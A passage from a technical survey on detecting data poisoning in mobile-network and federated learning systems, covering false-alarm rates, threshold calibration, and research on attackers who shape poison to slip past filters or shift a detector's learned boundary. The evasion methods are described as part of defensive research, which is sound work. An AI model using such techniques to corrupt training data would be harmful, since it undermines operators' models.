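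When clients' signals combine in the air, the receiver never gets the individual updates separately. This makes detection harder than encryption does, because an auditor with the right key could still read each encrypted update. The limit on a client's transmission power also limits its influence, but clients with stronger channels can have more. Suppose the weakest honest client has a channel strength of 0.1 and transmits at full amplitude, so its signal arrives at 0.1. Honest clients with stronger channels reduce their amplitude to match. A malicious client with a channel strength of 1 can ignore this rule and transmit at full amplitude, so its signal arrives ten times as strong.

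Researchers have proposed splitting the clients into groups that transmit one after another. The server gets one sum per group and can compare the sums or take their median. The same idea works with secure aggregation. Larger groups hide each client better but are more likely to contain an attacker. The table shows the chance that a group chosen at random from 100 clients contains only honest ones.

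| Clients per group | 5 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 32% |

With 20 attackers and groups of five, about two-thirds of the sums would include a malicious update, so the median of the sums would no longer be safe. Groups of two would leave most of the sums clean, but over-the-air aggregation would need 50 transmission slots instead of one. If the server flags a group, it also has to discard the updates of any honest clients in it.

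## How many false alarms can a network afford?

Nearly every detector discards some clean data along with the poisoned data. If attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. A small number of false flags can still damage a model if they are concentrated in one kind of data.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the anomaly scores of clean records follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of poisoned records follow the same curve centred on 3. The two curves overlap, so raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more poisoned records.

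Precision follows from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

The table applies this formula to the two bell curves when one record in 1,000 is poisoned.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 27% |
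| 4 | 15.9% | 0.003% | 83% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The curve runs from a detector that flags nothing to one that flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along the curve, but only a better anomaly score can improve the curve itself.

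The best point depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed poisoned record costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the average cost per record is

$$b\,(1-r)\,C_m+(1-b)\,f\,C_f$$

Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and one record in 1,000 is poisoned. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile only if it adds at least about 10 percentage points of detection for each extra percentage point of false alarms. Going from 3 to 2 adds about 16, but going from 2 to 1 adds only one, so the operator should stop at 2. If a miss does only 10 times as much harm, the operator should stop at 3. In practice, the harm per miss varies, because a backdoor may do nothing until enough poisoned samples get through.

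### Most alarms can be false even with a good detector

People often judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out its consequences for detecting computer intrusions. He imagined a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is a sign of an intrusion.

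Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means that only 66% of its alarms are real. This share, the detector's precision, falls to 58% if it catches 70% of intrusions. Axelsson then groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%.

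Mobile networks produce even more records. Alimohammadi and colleagues' Open RAN detector caught 98.29% of slightly inflated measurements, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If 500 users each send one record a second, the controller receives 1.8 million records an hour. The next table assumes that the detector performs as well with 500 users as it did with 50.

| Share of records poisoned | Poisoned records per hour | Caught | False flags | Precision |
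|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,769 | 180 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | about 18 | 180 | 9% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0% |

The detector raises about 180 false flags an hour whether or not anyone is attacking. That figure is rough, because a published rate of 0.01% could have been rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would mean 90 to 270 false flags an hour.

As the false-alarm rate rises, a single flag quickly becomes poor evidence of poisoning. Salmi and Bogucka's filter for edge-computing requests had a false-alarm rate of about 3.1%. If one request in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 3% of the requests it flagged would be poisoned, even if it caught every poisoned request. Its precision was much higher in their simulation, largely because about 11% of the requests there were poisoned.

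Grouping consecutive flags into incidents reduces the number of alarms to investigate. The Open RAN detector reads each user's records in overlapping sequences, so one odd minute may well trigger several flags in a row. If false flags came in runs of ten, 180 flags an hour would amount to 18 incidents. But an attack on one user would also produce a run of flags, so grouping wouldn't necessarily improve precision.

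### How much poison do researchers test with?

A detector looks more precise when a larger share of the data is poisoned. Suppose a detector catches 80% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 20% of the items are poisoned, 80% of its flags are correct. If 1% are poisoned, 14% of its flags are correct, and if 0.1% are poisoned, fewer than 2% are.

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and describe 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark. They show that this share is hard to believe in a large system, since it would mean controlling 60,000 devices in a dataset with about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. On that dataset, the attack they tested had no effect even on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of the clients were malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) also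 criticises the literature for unrealistic assumptions about the percentage of compromised clients.

An attacker may be able to control a large share of clients cheaply by creating fake ones instead of hacking real ones. Using a cost model with about 3,400 honest clients, *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that a 5% malicious share costs \$179 with fake clients and \$17,000 with compromised ones. A 20% share costs \$850 with fake clients, and in the experiment it lowered accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points. This matters for services that let anyone's phone join the training. An operator that trains only on its own base stations can check the list of participants, but if it has five stations, a single hijacked one gives the attacker a 20% share.

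It is harder to say how often studies leave out false alarms, because Khan and colleagues did not count this. Some of the experiments described so far include false-alarm figures, while others report only how well the final model worked.

Khan and colleagues found that around half of the papers they examined gave every client data with the same distribution. Such tests have no honest clients with unusual data, so any false-alarm rate published from them would probably underestimate the rate in a mobile network.

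### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm during data collection may only remove a clean record from the training set. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the Open RAN detector would remove 180 of 1.8 million clean records, which is unlikely to harm a model if the removed records are a random selection.

A false alarm does more harm when the flagged item is also part of a live service, like the 31 legitimate requests that Salmi and Bogucka's filter lost. Blocking the sender does even more harm. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, as one of several responses, blocking the base-station unit that sent a suspicious measurement. Suppose 500 users share three base stations and the controller blocks a station after any flag. With 180 false flags an hour, each honest station would trigger a block about once a minute. The controller would then receive no data on that station's users and could no longer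 manage their connections. Alimohammadi and colleagues would reserve blocking for large deviations, but they tested only dropping records.

Alarms also take up staff time. If checking a flag took five minutes, an hour's 180 flags would take 15 hours to check. Staff would probably stop checking them. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he turned to research on power stations, paper mills and other plants. It suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

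Checking a flag takes longer when it comes from a neural network, because the output doesn't show what caused it. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this could reduce operators' trust in their detector and complicate the response to an incident. They suggest combining the detector with simple statistical thresholds, which would at least let an engineer see which measurement was too high.

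### Losing the samples that matter

For training, it matters more which samples the detector removes than how many. A false-alarm rate is an average over different groups of clean data:

$$f=\sum_g w_g f_g$$

where $w_g$ is a group's share of the clean records and $f_g$ is the false-alarm rate within it. If a group makes up 0.01% of the records, the detector can delete all of it while its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.01%.

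This is a realistic worry in a mobile network. For one user or cell, 0.01% of a year is 53 minutes, about as long as the surge in calls and messages around midnight on New Year's Eve. In a city with 10,000 cells, 0.01% of the records is a full year of data from one cell, which might be the cell that covers a stadium. A forecaster trained without such records will predict the next surge poorly, which may be why Zheng and Li's filter raised the squared error on calls in Trentino.

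An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how an overall score can hide such a loss. They took a training set of small photographs in ten equally large classes and removed 90% of the images from nine of them. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the average accuracy across the ten classes fell to 52%. Their figures imply that accuracy on the nine reduced classes fell from about 70% to 48%. Overall accuracy stayed high because the model got better at recognising the one large class, which apparently also dominated the test images.

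Khan and colleagues removed the images themselves rather than using a detector, so their experiment doesn't show how often a detector would remove such images. It does show that, after filtering the training data, an operator should measure the model's error separately for busy nights, rural cells and other unusual cases, and compare it with the error of a model trained on unfiltered data.

### Honest clients with unusual data

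In federated learning, repeated false alarms can exclude all of an honest client's data from training. Suppose 100 honest base stations take part and the server rejects five in every round, so the false-alarm rate is 5% whichever stations it rejects. If it spreads the rejections evenly, each station still contributes to about 95% of the rounds. But the model learns nothing from five rural stations if the server rejects those same five every time.

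*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that defences which judge clients by their updates misclassify legitimate updates as malicious when the clients' data are non-IID, reducing accuracy. Alhawas and Rassam also warn that such differences between clients can undermine anomaly detection and robust averaging at the edge.

Khan and colleagues' tests of FLDetector provide the clearest numbers. This defence predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and gives the client a suspicion score based on how far the actual update differs from the prediction. It then divides the clients into two groups and removes the group with the higher average score. The server restarts training after the removal, so a false alarm can also waste all the training done so far.

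In one test on pictures of clothing, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. FLDetector removed about 50 of the 80 honest clients (62%) and 14 of the 20 malicious ones (70%), a precision of 22%. On handwritten digits, it removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones, which would have raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%.

These results come from an attack that Khan and colleagues designed to confuse FLDetector, so they don't measure how many honest clients the detector would exclude just because their data are unusual. When clients trained for longer before sending each update, the false-alarm rates in the same two tests were only 6% and 1%, but the detector missed every malicious client.

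Unusual honest clients can cause missed attacks as well as false alarms. Khan and colleagues tried FLDetector on handwriting from real people, which varies more from client to client than the artificially divided data in the other tests. It flagged no clients, honest or malicious, because the honest updates already differed so much that the malicious ones did not stand out.

Robust averaging may also reduce accuracy less than these examples suggest. With the trimmed mean and no attack, accuracy on the clothing pictures fell from 88% to 86% as clients' data became more different under one method of dividing it, and from 89% to 84% under another. But these are averages over all clients. Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed reported results for individual clients, so a defence could fail the same few clients in every round without this showing in the published figures.

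An unreliable connection can make an honest device look suspicious too. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies a different threat, in which an attacker manipulates training to reconstruct clients' private data. Its detectors had false-alarm rates of up to 33.9% in tests with ten clients. The paper warns that ordinary differences caused by missed updates can look like an attack, although its detectors still worked well in simulations where only 30% of clients took part in each round. Phones and sensors with poor reception often miss updates, so a poisoning detector that tracks clients from round to round could face the same problem.

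### When normal traffic changes

A detector can also start raising false alarms because the network has changed since its owner set the threshold. Engineers call this drift, and *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes its forms by splitting the probability of a record into two parts:

$$P(X,y)=P(X)\,P(y\mid X)$$

*X* stands for the measurements and *y* for what the model should predict. In feature drift, the distribution of the measurements, *P*(*X*), changes, but the relationship between *X* and *y* does not. For example, a new housing estate may make busy evenings more common, while a busy evening is still followed by the same level of overnight traffic. In concept drift, the relationship between *X* and *y* changes. For example, a software upgrade might make phones download videos in advance, so the same evening traffic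 is followed by less traffic overnight.

A filter that scores the measurements tends to react to feature drift. One that uses a model's prediction error, such as Trim, can react to concept drift even if the measurements resemble earlier ones.

A small shift in clean scores can cause many more false alarms. If clean scores follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. If a change in the season or an equipment upgrade then raises all clean scores by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 2.72 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.33%. The network with 500 users would go from 180 false flags an hour to nearly 6,000.

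New users can have a similar effect. The experiment in *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks* (2022) began with one kind of user behaviour and introduced two others during a 16-minute test. The last kind differed most, both in how often users sent packets and in what pattern. A detector trained only on the first kind could easily have mistaken these new users for an attack.

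Mobile networks can already respond to drift by retraining their models. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes provisions in the 3GPP mobile standards that allow a drop in a model's performance to trigger retraining automatically. In Open RAN, the slower of the network's two controllers monitors the deployed applications and decides when their models need retraining.

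Mechanisms that adapt a model to changing traffic can work against a poison filter. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) presents a traffic forecaster that adjusts its model gradually while its recent errors follow their usual distribution. When the errors move away from that distribution, it treats this as a change in traffic and learns from the new data much faster. Poisoned records could also cause a sudden rise in error, and the forecaster would then learn faster from the very records that a filter is meant to delete.

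Comparing several base stations can help distinguish an attack from a legitimate change. CellScope, the system described in *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016), compares new batches of data with existing models of the network. The number of models that show a problem indicates whether it affects one base station or a wider area. A city-wide change is more likely to come from a holiday or an upgrade than from one hijacked station. But a concert affects only a few stations, and an attacker who controls many could imitate a city-wide change, so this comparison works better as a second check than as the basis for a final decision.

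### Calibrating the threshold

One way to control false alarms is to set the threshold with trusted data, as Paudice and colleagues did with a high percentile of clean scores. Conformal calibration turns this idea into a guarantee that works with any anomaly score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train the detector on one set of clean records.
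2. Score *n* other clean records, called the calibration set.
3. Compare each new record *x* with them by computing its p-value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(X_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

4. Flag the record if *p*(*x*) is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate.

A new record's p-value is one plus the number of calibration records that look at least as unusual, divided by one plus the total number of calibration records. If 4 out of 999 do, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A clean record from the same distribution as the calibration records is equally likely to fall at any rank among them, so it has at most a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value this small.

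Low false-alarm rates require a lot of trusted data, because with *n* clean calibration records the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). A rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 records. With exactly that number, the detector flags a new record only if it scores higher than all of them, so the highest calibration score alone sets the threshold.

As Bates and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 9,999 records and a target of 0.01%, the true false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the target. An operator with an unlucky calibration set would keep getting too many false alarms until somebody replaced the set. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds with high probability for the particular set in use, but it can detect fewer outliers.

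Calibration can also target precision directly. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of *m* new records from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *qk*/*m*, and flags the first *k* records. The expected share of false alarms among the flagged records is at most *q*.

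Suppose an operator wants at most 10% of flags to be false. With 1.8 million records an hour and one in 1,000 poisoned, the procedure needs about 9,000 calibration records to be able to flag the poisoned records. If one in 100,000 is poisoned, it needs about 900,000. A network with 500 users produces that many records in half an hour, but they would cover only one time of day. They would also include long runs of similar records from the same users, and the guarantee assumes that the records are independent.

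#### When the trusted data contain poison

Few operators can be sure that 10,000 records are clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) finds that a few outliers in the calibration set usually make the detector too reluctant to flag records. Suppose 20 of the 9,999 calibration records are poisoned and have very high scores. A new poisoned record with a slightly lower score then gets a p-value of at least 21/10,000, or 0.21%. This is above a threshold of 0.01%, so the detector doesn't flag the record, though the false-alarm rate stays low. The paper's proof assumes that the outliers are not adversarial, meaning that nobody designed them to upset the calibration.

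Deleting the most suspicious calibration records without checking them can raise the false alarm rate. If the operator deletes the top 50 and only 20 are poisoned, the 30 most unusual clean records are deleted too. The detector then flags about 0.3% of new clean records instead of 0.01%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring records and remove only the confirmed outliers. In the example, this would take 50 labels instead of 9,999. In their experiments on real datasets, the method improved detection while keeping false alarms under control. The person must be able to recognise an outlier, which is easier with a fraudulent payment than with a slightly inflated network measurement.

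Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate for clean records across the whole network, not within each cell, so the false alarms can still all fall on an unusual cell such as the stadium. The operator could calibrate each type of cell separately, but would then need thousands of trusted records for every type.

#### Thresholds that follow the data

A threshold that adjusts as the network changes can reduce the false alarms caused by drift. *A Deep Anomaly Detection System for IoT-Based Smart Buildings* (Cicero, Guarascio and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for sensor readings that is small enough to run on edge devices. It is designed to detect faults, fires and break-ins rather than poisoned data, but normal behaviour changes over time in that setting too.

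An expert first selects some normal readings to train an autoencoder. If the autoencoder's error on a new reading is below a threshold, the system labels the reading normal and uses it to update the autoencoder. The system gradually discards old data, so the device stores little.

A detector that learns only from readings below its alarm threshold adapts best when conditions change gradually. If a building gets a new heating system overnight, all the new readings may exceed the threshold. The detector would then never learn from them and would keep raising alarms until a person stepped in. A higher threshold would let it adapt sooner, but would also let more bad data into its model of normal behaviour.

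### Softer responses to an alarm

An operator can also make each false alarm less harmful by using a defence that gives suspicious updates less weight, which Khan and colleagues distinguish from defences that filter them out. FLTrust, for example, weights each client's update by its similarity to one that the server computes from its own small dataset.

The same idea works for individual training samples. Suppose 500 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, and a detector flags 400 of them along with 475 clean ones. The operator can delete the flagged samples or keep them at a fifth of their normal weight:

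| Response | Poisoned share of the total weight | Influence kept by flagged clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 5.0% | 100% |
| Reduce the weight to one fifth | 1.9% | 20% |
| Delete | 1.1% | 0% |

If the operator reduces the weight of flagged records instead of deleting them, five flagged records from New Year's Eve count as much as one ordinary record, so the model can still learn something from them. However, nearly twice as much poison remains as after deletion, which is a bigger risk if the operator is worried about a backdoor.

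Training is rarely urgent, so an operator can quarantine flagged records and return them if a second check clears them. In the example with 18 poisoned records and 180 false flags an hour, suppose the second check recognises 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. About 16 true flags and 9 false ones remain each hour, so precision rises from 9% to 64%, but overall detection falls from 98% to 88%.

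This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both look for sudden jumps, both would probably flag a concert. A second check should therefore use other evidence, such as measurements from neighbouring stations, event calendars or maintenance logs. Cicero and colleagues describe a system, READ-IoT, that applies fixed rules first and then checks the result with a learned model, but they criticise it for being tied to specific situations.

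Live control leaves less time for this. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. In Open RAN, waiting can also provide better evidence, since Alimohammadi and colleagues found that their detector improved with more consecutive reports. A controller that must act within a second can't wait long, but it could keep its last trusted setting while it collects a few more reports.

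Responses can also depend on the size of the deviation. In an example policy from Alimohammadi and colleagues, the controller drops every flagged record, reports moderate and large deviations to the network's administrators, and blocks the sender only for large ones. This would spare staff many minor alarms and make wrongful blocks rarer.

But a large deviation is not always strong evidence of an attack. On a concert night, the record from a stadium's station may deviate far more than one that an attacker has raised by 20%, so this policy could block the honest station and only drop the attacker's record. It would be safer to require independent evidence before blocking a station, and to use the size of the deviation mainly to decide which alarms staff should check first.

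## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can keep every poisoned sample just inside it. In tests on spam emails, poisoned samples designed to evade five common detectors passed all of them and raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%. The same approach had almost no effect on other data. Many detectors also learn what is normal from data that an attacker can influence, so the attacker may be able to move the threshold as well.

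### The room below the threshold

Suppose the hourly load of a cell follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a filter deletes every record above 130. An attacker supplies 5% of all records and sets each of them to just under 130. The filter catches none of them. How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to learn from the data:

| What the operator estimates | Clean data | Poisoned data |
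|---|---|---|
| Average load | 100 | 101.5 |
| Load exceeded in 5% of hours | 116 | 130 |

The average barely changes, but an operator who plans capacity for the busiest hours would buy equipment the cell doesn't need. A stricter limit of 120 would reduce that error, but it would also delete 2.3% of the clean records, all from busy hours.

The detection rate is zero in both rows, so it can't be used to judge the damage. When the attacker knows the filter, a more useful measure is the most harm that samples can do while still passing it.

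Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the filter, because security experts consider it bad practice to rely on secrecy and because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. Luo and colleagues built an attacker that did roughly this against spectrum sensing.

### A limit on the worst case

Steinhardt and colleagues treat a filter as the boundary of an allowed region *F*, such as the ball around each class average in the sphere defence. The attacker may add any samples that lie inside *F*. If there are *n* clean samples and ε*n* poisoned ones, the trained model's average loss (its error as measured in training) is limited to approximately

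$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(x,y;\theta)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data and ℓ is the loss on one sample. To see why the limit holds, pick any model θ:

1. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean samples and the poison that passes the filter. The trained model's total is therefore no higher than θ's.
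2. The total for θ is highest if every poisoned sample is the worst one that the filter allows.
3. A loss is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean samples alone cannot exceed its total.

Every choice of θ gives a valid limit, and the formula takes the lowest. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and at most 0.2 on any sample the filter allows. With 30% poison added, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. If the filter allowed samples with a loss of 5, 3% poison would raise the limit to 0.03 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.18.

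The result relies on several assumptions. The loss on new data must be close to the loss on the clean training data, and deleting clean outliers must not change the model much. The second assumption may not hold, because Steinhardt and colleagues set the thresholds in their illustration at the 70th percentile, so each filter deletes 30% of the clean samples. Training must also find the model with the lowest loss, which it can do for simple classifiers but not reliably for neural networks. Finally, the calculation needs clean data, so it can help assess a filter during design but does not provide a guarantee for a system in use.

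The method also constructs an attack, which shows how close the limit is to the damage an attacker can actually cause. The table gives the results for a filter given the true class averages.

| Dataset | Clean samples | Features | Poison added | Highest error found | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 4% | 10% |
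| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 23% | Loose |

On the two image datasets, the attack's training loss almost matched the calculated limit, so the limit was tight. The gap was wide on the reviews and on a set of Enron emails, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts, which real text can't have.

The film reviews were still easy to attack, and the error rose from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the allowed region without moving positive and negative reviews further apart. A raw radio recording of 128 I/Q samples has only 256 features, but many of them reflect noise and the channel, so it could have a similar weakness. These results can't show whether it does, because most modulation classifiers are neural networks. A limit on the average loss also gives little assurance against a backdoor.

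### Poison fitted to five filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters with a linear support vector machine as the classifier. The filters were the sphere defence, the slab defence, nearest-neighbour screening, one that scored training loss, and one that scored distance from the main patterns in the data. Each filter deleted the most suspicious 5% of every class, so it removed more samples in total than the attacker added.

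| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | About 1% | Almost unchanged |

The researchers ran the filters one at a time and judged each attack by its result against the filter that worked best. Combining the filters would probably not have helped much, since the attacker designed the poison to pass them all. The attacks did little damage to the digit classifier, as the certified limit had predicted for small amounts of poison.

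None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Results like those of Paudice and colleagues are therefore limited evidence that a filter can stop an attacker who knows about it, because the optimised attack that their filter stopped was not designed to get past it.

In the experiments, the attacker saw the clean training data and the test data and knew how the defender trained the model. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the attacks generally still worked, but the filter based on training loss became a real obstacle. Keeping the training method secret may therefore give some protection. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, can make the model easier to poison, even though it limits the effect of any single sample. This is because the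 model becomes less able to fit a few poisoned samples without changing its other answers.

Later work has looked beyond filtering. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* distinguishes removing outliers before training from designing a training method that tolerates them. Paracha (2026) combines data cleaning with adversarial training in SecureLearn, which kept accuracy above 90% on four kinds of model against three poisoning attacks. These tests don't rule out an attack designed to defeat SecureLearn, a gap that certified limits are meant to close. Recent federated detectors can also be evaded. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned data generated by a diffusion model largely got past the eleven defences they tested on five datasets, one of them wireless.

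### When the detector learns from the poison

The attacks described so far evade a fixed boundary. But detectors often estimate the boundary from the data they check, and poisoned data can distort that estimate in two ways.

Masking means that poison widens the range a detector accepts as normal until the poison falls inside it. For example, suppose 100 clean values come from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean has a limit of 13. Adding ten poisoned values of 15 raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so the limit rises to 15.6 and all ten pass.

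Swamping means that poison makes clean data look unusual. Suppose a rule flags anything more than 3 away from the average, and an attacker adds 50 values of 13 to the same clean data. The average moves from 10 to 11, so the rule now accepts values from 8 to 14, including the poison. The share of clean values it flags rises from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the flagged values are all low. In a mobile network, these might be records from quiet rural cells. If the operator responds to the extra alarms by loosening the threshold, more poison can get in.

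Swamping required a third of the data in this example, but it can require far less. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack on an open-source spam filter in which 1% of the training messages were spam containing legitimate words. The filter then blocked 40% of legitimate messages. The filter is a classifier, not an anomaly detector, but the effect on users is the same, and they would probably switch it off.

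### Poisoned traffic detectors and a robust replacement

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied masking in a detector for an internet backbone. The detector looked for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. They used traffic measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites.

Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. Four patterns were enough for Abilene. The detector splits each measurement *y*(*t*) into the part that these patterns explain and a remainder $y_a(t)$, and raises an alarm if

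$$\lVert y_a(t)\rVert^2>Q$$

where *Q* is a threshold based on the usual size of the remainder. If an attacker adds irregular traffic to one route during the training week, PCA can mistake the variation on that route for a normal pattern. A later flood on the same route then leaves a smaller remainder.

In the 2009 experiment, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated floods without poison. When the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, an attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one site raised the share of missed floods to 28%. An attacker who could see the whole network and its future traffic raised it to 38%. With 20% extra traffic, the detector did little better than random guessing. In the 2008 version of the experiment, reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues), misses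 rose from 4% to 24% for the same 10% increase.

Spreading the poisoning over several weeks let the attacker add less traffic at a time. The operator retrained the detector each week on the previous week's data, leaving out whatever the detector had flagged. When the attacker raised the traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Reaching the same miss rate in a single week took about 18% extra traffic. On the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic, so most of the poison went into the next week's training data.

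The multi-week test used simulated traffic that kept the same weekly pattern. The real Abilene records changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. This is a serious limitation because mobile traffic changes too.

ANTIDOTE, the proposed replacement, looks for the directions in which traffic varies most according to the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the standard deviation:

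$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert a\rVert=1}\operatorname{MAD}(Ya)$$

*Y* contains the traffic measurements and *a* is a candidate direction. A minority of extreme measurements affects this search much less. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from the median and median absolute deviation of the remainders, and allows for more large remainders than a bell curve would give.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that the replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, and the original performed similarly without poison. With 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE's balance of detections and false alarms became only slightly worse, while the original's became much worse. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, also report that ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false-alarm rate under poisoning. All of this evidence comes from one research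 group and a wired network.

Robust estimates reduce masking but do not remove it. In the earlier example with ten poisoned values of 15, a limit based on the median and MAD rises only from 13 to about 13.5, so the rule still flags all ten. With 30 poisoned values, the limit rises to about 14.9, and an attacker could avoid detection by choosing 14.8 instead of 15. A minority of poisoned values cannot move the median arbitrarily far, but they may still move it far enough for a useful attack.

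### Interfering with a sensor

Small devices that keep learning after installation have the same weakness, and an attacker may not have to touch their software. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) tested a detector that uses a vibration sensor to find faults in factory machines. Their test machine was two cooling fans glued together, one healthy and the other with a weight on one blade, which caused an unusual vibration at 2.88 hertz.

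The sensor took 100 readings a second, and the detector examined 800 at a time, or eight seconds of vibration. A machine can have several normal ways of running, so the detector keeps a separate autoencoder $f_j$ for each. Its anomaly score is the smallest of their errors:

$$s(x)=\min_j\ \operatorname{error}\big(x,f_j(x)\big)$$

During the training period, the detector also measures the distance between the average of recent readings and the average it learned, scaled to be about 1 when nothing has changed. If the scaled distance exceeds 2, the detector treats the readings as another normal state of the machine and trains a new autoencoder on that state.

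Ino and colleagues used sound to disturb the sensor while the healthy fan was running, so that its readings resembled those of the faulty fan. The distance passed 2, and the detector learned these readings as a second normal state. When they later ran the faulty fan, the poisoned detector's score stayed below the alarm threshold of 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it classified the fault as normal. A detector trained without interference had flagged the faulty fan.

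Adding an autoencoder can only lower the minimum in the formula, so every new normal state makes the detector more tolerant, whether the state is real or false. An operator could require a person to approve each new state, or check it against a second type of sensor. Either safeguard would make a self-learning device less convenient.

The experiment shows this attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. It covered one kind of fault, used an alarm threshold the researchers chose by hand, and ran the detector's calculations on a PC instead of a small device. The researchers also assumed the user never looks at what the detector is learning. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study a related risk in tools that detect changes in malware. They note that these tools have a different purpose from malware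 classifiers and use different techniques, so findings about poisoned classifiers do not automatically apply to them.

### A trusted reference set

If the detector learns what is normal only from trusted records, new poison cannot move its boundary. The earlier results on handwritten digits show how much difference this can make. On the dog and fish images, an attack with 30% poison raised the error to 22% when the filter estimated the class averages from the poisoned data. With the true averages, the error was guaranteed not to exceed 10%.

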